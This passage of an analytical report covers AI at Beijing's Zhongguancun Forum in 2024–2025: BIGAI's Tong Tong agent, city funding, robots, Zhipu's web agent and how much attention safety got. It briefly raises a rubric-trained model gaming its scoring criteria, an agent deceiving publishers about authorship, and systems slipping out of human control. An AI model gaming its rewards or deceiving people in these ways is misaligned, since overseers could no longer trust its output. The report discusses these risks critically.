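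Researchers at the institute also said that Tong Tong had a complete mind and value system like that of a three- or four-year-old. The age is based on BIGAI's own Tong Test, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024). The test draws on assessments of how infants and young children develop. It covers vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, as well as values, and sorts systems into five levels. It appeared in a 2023 paper in *Engineering* with Zhu as last author (cited in *On the Emergence of Symmetrical Reality*, 2024).

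BIGAI therefore built the agent, the test and the simulator the test runs in. This is a reasonable way to develop a system, but it makes the results weak evidence for claims about it, because designers tend to test for what their system does well. Neither the municipal article nor the brochure names an outside tester. The brochure now says that Tong Tong has the intelligence of a child of five or six, after "many comparative tests". Even a sound, high score in a simulated room doesn't show that Tong Tong could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make sense of it, as a real three-year-old can.

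A later paper, *TongSIM* (2025), shows how a broader comparison might work. The researchers placed general multimodal models, which handle both images and text, in virtual homes and gave them eight types of task, such as counting objects, setting a table and packing luggage. The models received camera views and a list of the objects in the scene, but no extra training. Outsiders could judge Tong Tong's age more easily if she and young children did the same tasks under the same conditions.

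The organisers named Tong Tong one of the forum's ten major achievements of 2024, and BIGAI presented a second version the following year.

### What the city promised to pay

Lin Jinhua, deputy director of the city's development and reform commission, set out the funding at the Pioneer Forum. The largest figure was more than 100 billion yuan over five years, and the largest award for a single project was 100 million. TMTPost (2024) listed the limits for each kind of work:

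| Purpose | Maximum support |
|---|---|
| Core technology for large models | 30 million yuan |
| Disruptive technology, such as new chip architectures and brain-like AI | 30 million yuan |
| Applications in areas such as robotics, medicine and education | 50 million yuan |
| AI research within major national strategic tasks | 100 million yuan |

These are ceilings, so they don't show how much a typical project would get or how many projects the city would choose. The 100 billion yuan is even harder to interpret. In both English accounts of the speech, the money is meant to improve the business or investment and financing environment, which suggests investment in companies, perhaps across several industries, rather than a research budget for AI. For comparison, the first phase of a city fund for AI had 26 projects and 350 million yuan two months earlier, according to *Beijing goes all out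 to fund AI tech* (Du, 2024).

Another figure from the same event, TMTPost's report that Zhongguancun's AI industry was worth 2.6 trillion yuan in 2023, is almost certainly wrong. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Core Output Value of Beijing's AI Industry to Surpass CNY 300 Billion* (2024), the city expected its core AI industry to grow by more than 12% and pass 300 billion yuan in 2024, which implies somewhat less than 270 billion for 2023. A translator probably turned 260 billion into 2.6 trillion. The city's forecast also meant that Beijing would reach the main target of its 2023–2025 plan a year early.

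The funding rules became more concrete in July, when Beijing published its "AI+" action plan for 2024 and 2025. In CSET's translation, the plan has the same ceiling of 50 million yuan for major applications, and the city would pay only a percentage of a project's investment. Teams would compete for five "benchmark" projects, in robotics, education, healthcare, culture and transport, with one winner each, and for ten smaller pilots, with up to three winners each. Companies could also get vouchers toward the cost of using or adapting a large model. By the end of 2025 the city wanted three to five advanced foundation models (general models that others build on) under domestic control, 100 good models for particular industries and 1,000 success stories, a term the plan did not define.

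One of the ten pilots was for content *anquan*. The city's internet regulator and police were to oversee a large model that automatically reviews text, images, audio and video, which would cut the cost of moderation and help platforms comply with the rules. Here *anquan* clearly includes censorship, with AI used to carry it out rather than treated as the source of the danger. The plan also promised "inclusive" supervision and a regulatory sandbox, where things can be tried out under looser rules.

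### Who spoke about risk

The official agenda listed no parallel forum on AI safety. Its sessions on technology governance covered intellectual property, technology and the rule of law, and data security. TMTPost mentioned a discussion of AI ethics and governance at the Pioneer Forum but named no speaker or specific danger, so most of the recorded discussion of risk comes from individual talks.

Long Teng said that China should seize the opportunities of AI, strengthen "AI security governance", expand international exchanges and upgrade its industries. *Specialists stress global AI governance body* (Fan, 2024) gives no further detail on what he wanted to govern. He Zhengyu, chief technology officer of the financial technology company Ant Group, was concerned with obstacles to using large models in business, including security, reliability, operating costs, the energy used by computing and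 hardware that sits idle much of the time.

Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University gave the most detailed account, on 28 April, at a forum on the future of the internet. His subject was what generative AI might do to Web 3.0, a proposed internet in which no central company controls people's data. He described three risks, which Wang and colleagues reported:

- Models make things up and repeat racial and gender bias from their training data. Deng thought some error was unavoidable, and pointed to Sora videos in which unrelated objects appear or left and right get mixed up.
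- Developers train models on material from the internet that may be private or under copyright. The output blends so many sources that nobody can trace where a given part came from, which makes it hard to check whether it is lawful.
- People can use generated speech, images and video for fraud and rumours, and the sheer volume may pollute the internet. Deng also raised the ethics of using AI to "resurrect" the dead.

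All three apply to Vidu, which ShengShu had launched the day before. Its technical report mentions "vast" numbers of training videos but not where they came from, and doesn't discuss misuse.

In *2024 ZGC Forum*, an opinion piece for CGTN, Chinese security researchers Gai and Yu (2024) also raised the risk of attacks on the models themselves, such as tampering with training data. They called for better ways to assess model safety. They also wrote of "controllable AI", by which they meant secure use and protection of data more than keeping control of a very capable system.

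None of these reported remarks deals with an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon, though reporters may have left such points out. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had signed an international statement in May 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. China Daily's account of his talk at the forum includes only a general warning that managing AI's risks was becoming more important.

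Zeng made the most specific proposal on governance, a global institution for AI development and governance under the United Nations. The headline of Fan's article credits "specialists" with the idea, but Zeng is the only person in the article who proposes it. He belonged to the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which began work in October 2023. According to the body's final report, *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), its members serve in a personal capacity, so his membership did not make the proposal Chinese government policy. China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024) reports that in September 2024 he argued that countries should govern AI because each faces risks it cannot fully foresee, not to compete for influence. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly moved partway toward such an institution by setting up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue, neither of which has the power to regulate.

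## 2025: seventeen AI events, agents, robots and the place of safety

The 2025 conference ran from 27 to 31 March, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 seemed to rival leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and several speakers at the AI sessions referred to it. Speakers in 2023 had argued over how far China lagged, but in 2025 they talked more about what to build with the models it had.

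Before the opening, Beijing Municipal Government's *Major Event Upcoming in Zhongguancun* (2025) listed 128 activities and more than 1,000 speakers. Zhang (2025), in *Nation's expertise in AI tech spotlighted*, counted 17 AI events involving more than 60 scientists, officials and company heads. Beijing Municipal Government's *2025 ZGC Forum Annual Conference Releases Scientific and Technological Achievements* (2025) reported that two of the ten achievements announced at the opening ceremony were in AI. Both were collections, one of AI applications in Beijing and one of the city's open-source projects, whereas the organisers had previously honoured SegGPT and Tong Tong individually. The open-source collection included the Tiangong robot, which universities and small companies can build on in their own research.

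### AI Day and the robots

AI Day was almost certainly Saturday 29 March. Global Times (2025) dates the launch of Tong Tong 2.0 to that Saturday and covers it together with the rest of AI Day. The AI Talent Development Forum also met that day, as did a forum on intelligent systems described in Harbin Engineering University's *Intelligent Systems* (2025). Other AI events were on the Friday and the Monday.

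The organisers' figures for AI Day were about 100 speeches, 20 roundtables and 50 releases, more than in 2024. The number of speeches is hard to reconcile with Zhang's figure of 60-odd participants, unless she counted only prominent participants or many people spoke more than once.

Nearly 100 robots from 15 companies worked at the venue as hosts, performers, receptionists and assistants. Zhang describes them all as humanoid. People's Daily (2025) says only that the organisers featured humanoids prominently, and describes robots that served coffee, wrote calligraphy and greeted visitors with small changes of expression. A conference is an easy place for a robot to work because it has flat floors, narrow tasks and engineers close by.

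Robot makers on a panel at the Future AI Pioneer Forum were fairly cautious about when embodied AI would have its "ChatGPT moment". China Electronics News (2025) printed five answers. Chen Jianyu, the founder of Robotera, thought it would take more than three years to make a robot that could do whatever a household asked. Leng Xiaokun, who chairs Leju Robotics, doubted that there would be a single moment. He said that hardware needs at least three to five years to get from the laboratory to industrial production, and that engineers then have to fit the AI to it. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University expected a step forward every year or two, starting with jobs such as picking goods in warehouses and processing food.

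Wang He, the founder of Galbot, said that his company's wheeled robots could already take goods off shelves, as they were doing at the venue. He expected humanoids to break through in that job in 2026. He said homes would be much harder, because a robot there has to be quiet and run for a long time, and steel arms are unsuitable for lifting an old person. Wang Zhongyuan, who by then headed BAAI, said that deep learning took ten years to get from a 2012 image-recognition contest to ChatGPT, and he thought robots might need only five.

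### Sifakis on autonomy, Lee on costs

The Pioneer Forum's best-known foreign speaker was Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for a method of automatically checking whether a system meets its specification. Speaking by video, he described autonomous systems as the last stage in the development of AI. He said organisations gradually replace people with autonomous agents because they want to automate further. He thought China was well placed for this because it has a broad industrial base and a single domestic market. *Experts praise country's vision of AI development* (Cheng, 2025) lists his examples as self-driving vehicles, smart cities, factories and farms.

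An error in these places can injure someone, so reliability matters more there than in a chatbot. Sifakis wanted China to work with "like-minded countries" on rules that reconcile development with safety, a narrower idea than the UN institution Zeng Yi had proposed a year earlier. A small group can agree on rules faster, but its rules don't bind the countries outside it, which may well include rivals. Neither Zhang nor Cheng reports which countries Sifakis had in mind or what the rules should require.

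Kai-Fu Lee, who also spoke at the forum, said that the cost of inference (running a trained model) was falling by a factor of ten each year. He expected this to set off a boom in applications in 2025, and China Daily (2025) quotes him calling 2025 the first year of large-scale use.

The rate is meaningful only for models of equal quality, since the newest model may cost more than last year's. The press accounts give no prices or model names to test it against. Lee also said that progress was shifting from training to inference. That shift reduces the saving, because a reasoning model generates a lot of text before it answers. If it needs ten times as much computing per answer, that cancels a whole year's fall in costs at Lee's rate.

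Lee's view of open source had changed even more. In 2023 he had warned Chinese companies not to rely on it too much, but now he said DeepSeek had proved that "closed-source AI has no future". DeepSeek's R1 removed much of his earlier objection because it was open, Chinese and close to the best models. But R1 did not show that closed models would fail, and some of the strongest models are still closed. Lee also had a commercial interest in the boom he predicted, as chairman of an investment firm and chief executive of the AI company 01.AI.

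### Tong Tong 2.0

*World's First General AI Robot Expected to Reach Age-6 Level by Year-End* (Yin, Lu and Li, 2025) reports that the new version of Tong Tong, BIGAI's virtual child, had better reasoning and conversation and more realistic behaviour. Tong Tong is software in a simulated world, despite the word "robot" in the title. Zhu Songchun said the system could serve as a "brain" for robots.

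The main claim was that Tong Tong now had the cognitive abilities of a child of five or six. Global Times put the first version at two to three years old, although in 2024 BIGAI researchers had said three to four. The reported gain is two or three years, depending on which starting point is right. Neither news report gives a test score, a list of tasks or a comparison with real children.

*Science* ran a feature on 28 March, the day before the launch. BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025) reproduces it in full, with a note that BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute supported the article. The feature is therefore closer to publicity than to independent support or a research paper, and it contains no results for version 2.0.

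The feature also describes a third part of Zhu's framework, alongside the agent's values and its model of the world. This part, C, is the "cognitive architecture" that handles reasoning, decisions and learning. In an example the feature gives from the Tong Test, an agent's response to a baby crying on the floor may reveal something about its common sense and its grasp of other people's needs. *The Tong Test*, a 2023 perspective article, proposes the test.

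Yin and colleagues reported that researchers expected Tong Tong to reach the full level of a six-year-old by late 2025. BIGAI's 2026 brochure still listed her age as five or six, so it is unclear whether she did.

Zhang and Global Times described Tong Tong 2.0 as the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI) system or agent. Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI used the usual definition of AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people at any real-world cognitive task, and told Cheng that AGI was at least five to ten years away. Even if Tong Tong 2.0 had the mind of a six-year-old, as BIGAI claims, it would not meet that definition.

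According to the feature, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, asked Zhu in a 2023 discussion how people could keep such agents under control. Zhu said he would start with the agent in a "cage" and gradually widen its abilities and values, as engineers did with robots and self-driving cars. He argued that developers can control an agent better if its architecture is explicit and they understand how it works. That is an advantage if the values staff can read and adjust are the ones that drive the agent's behaviour. But parts of Tong Tong are neural networks, which are much harder to read. The plan also needs a reliable test of whether an agent is safe enough for the next step, and Zhu's reported answer doesn't include one.

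### Zhipu's agent

On 31 March Zhipu launched AutoGLM Rumination at the forum, an agent that researches questions on the web and can also act there. Global Times' *Chinese start-up launches new AI agent amid sector's 'explosive growth'* (2025) places the launch at a side event. In one demonstration the agent browsed the web, analysed what it found and wrote a 10,000-character report. In another it tried to earn money by searching for a publication that wanted articles, writing one to fit the requirements and submitting it by email.

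The agent combines several models. A base model with 32 billion parameters handles language, and a second model derived from it has extra training in reasoning. The Rumination model alternates between reasoning and searching, so that what it reads can change what it looks for next. AutoGLM operates web pages. According to Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches AutoGLM Rumination* (2025), this lets the agent use sites without a public API, such as the social network Xiaohongshu.

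Zhipu trained the Rumination model by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. Zhipu's *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025) explains that the scores came from known correct answers or, for open-ended questions, from a list of criteria. Criteria allow training on reports with no single right answer, but the model may learn to satisfy the list without being accurate.

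Zhipu kept its promise to release models openly on 14 April, at least in part. The release included the Rumination model, which has four tools, for searching, clicking on a result, opening a website and finishing. These tools don't let it fill in a form or send an email. The list of released models did not include AutoGLM, the component that carries out actions.

The company made several claims for its technology, and most of the numbers concern other parts of it:

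| Claim or result | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Matches DeepSeek's R1, up to eight times faster, with one-thirtieth of the computing resources | The reasoning model GLM-Z1-Air |
| Best results in five environments of AgentBench, a test of agents | The AutoGLM series |
| 88.1 on the factual test SimpleQA with search tools, against 83.9 for R1 | The chat model GLM-4-32B |
| More advanced than OpenAI's Deep Research | The new agent, with no score in the launch reports |

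The SimpleQA result is the easiest to interpret, because Zhipu gave all the models the same basic search tools and averaged three runs on nearly 500 questions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the chat model scored 63.8 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 63.9. These are good results for a fairly small model, but they don't measure whether the agent's long reports are accurate or how often it completes a task.

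Zhipu also said the agent was the first in the world to combine deep research with practical operation. The Chinese start-up Monica had shown its own agent, Manus, earlier that month, so the claim depends on a narrow definition. The launch version was also a preview that mainly supported research, and Zhipu planned to add more actions over the next two weeks. Its clearest advantage was that it was free, while OpenAI offered Deep Research only to paying users, as Caixin's *Chinese Startup Zhipu Takes Aim at OpenAI With Free AI Agent* (2025) noted.

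Software that sends articles to publishers for money could also flood them with poor work or deceive them about who wrote it. Zhipu and 16 other Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, promising to test their systems rigorously, be more transparent and advance safety research, particularly on agents. The public description of the April models contains performance scores but no safety results.

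### City and district plans

Zhang mentions two AI announcements by the city: a "frontier algorithm collaborative innovation matrix" and AI100, a programme for young researchers. She gives no members, budget or selection rules for either. Judging only by their names, the first may be a network for joint research and the second a group of about a hundred people.

Haidian district launched its AI Innovation Block at the 2024 forum. In 2025 Xiao Dan, a Haidian official, presented the block's first year and the plan for its next phase. The district would support it with funding, space, data infrastructure, talent and finance, categories broad enough to fit almost any industrial project. Zhang calls the progress "remarkable" but gives no figures for tenants or money and mentions no completed buildings.

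Yang Renquan, deputy secretary of Haidian's Communist Party committee, said the district had more than 1,300 AI companies, 26 AI unicorns and 76 registered large models, according to Huanqiu (2025), the Chinese-language site of Global Times. The forum's figures for all of Beijing were more than 2,400 companies and 36 unicorns, so Haidian had over half of the companies and nearly three-quarters of the unicorns. Much of this strength predates the block, and the totals don't measure what it added. Yang also counted DeepSeek among the teams that came from Haidian, although the company is based in Hangzhou.

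The forum also produced a forecast that China's AI industry would reach 1.7 trillion yuan within ten years. Beijing alone now aims for a core AI industry of more than 1 trillion yuan by the end of 2027, so the forecast either was very cautious or used a narrower definition of the industry.

### Where safety came up

The clearest example of a safety discussion was at a conference for young AI researchers and entrepreneurs on 28 March, a supporting event outside the main AI Day. Haidian's science and technology association hosted it, and Tsinghua University's science park helped run it. Zeng Yi gave one of the two keynotes, on AI for good and sustainable development. He directs a Beijing laboratory for AI safety and "superalignment", which means keeping systems more capable than people in line with human aims. Huanqiu gives the talk's title but none of its arguments.

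Wang Meiyan, vice-chair of the city's science and technology association, asked the participants to discuss AI safety and data privacy in depth. Yang wanted young researchers to be "gatekeepers" of ethics as well as bold explorers. Neither named a particular danger or announced a rule. The other keynote was about drone swarms, and later talks covered robots, new materials and digital health, so safety was a theme of the event but not the main one.

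Shanghai's World AI Conference gave safety far more attention four months later. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, describes the 26 to 28 July meeting in detail. Premier Li Qiang opened it, said that people should always control AI and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. The conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, including shared safety testing, emergency response and exchange of information about threats.

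One of its two plenary sessions covered development and safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the main forum, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, said that systems that control their own training might develop beyond human control. Concordia AI counted 16 smaller forums on safety and governance, out of more than 100.

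The comparison is a little unfair to Beijing, because Shanghai's conference is entirely about AI while the Zhongguancun Forum covers all of science. The Shanghai conference drew 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions, according to China Daily's *Who they are* (2025). Concordia AI attended the opening and hosted a forum there, so its account is unusually thorough. Concordia AI also cautions that the action plan appeared under the conference's name, not the central government's, and that no agency has clear responsibility for carrying it out. Even so, Shanghai had a head of government, a detailed document and explicit mention of catastrophic risks, and the published accounts of the Beijing sessions contain nothing comparable.

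Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), which covers January to March, does not mention the forum. The issue is long and includes a technical standards plan published on 27 March, the day the forum opened, so timing alone probably doesn't explain the omission. It mentions Zhongguancun only in the name of a national laboratory whose experts had written about catastrophic AI risks. It also mentions BAAI as a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that later ran Shanghai's safety plenary. Beijing's institutions were therefore active on safety, but they did their most visible work elsewhere.

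The core session of the 2026 AI Day, on 27 March, was about open-source AI, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. AI events under the forum's name continued into the autumn, and Beijing Daily reported one on AI in cities on 10 November.
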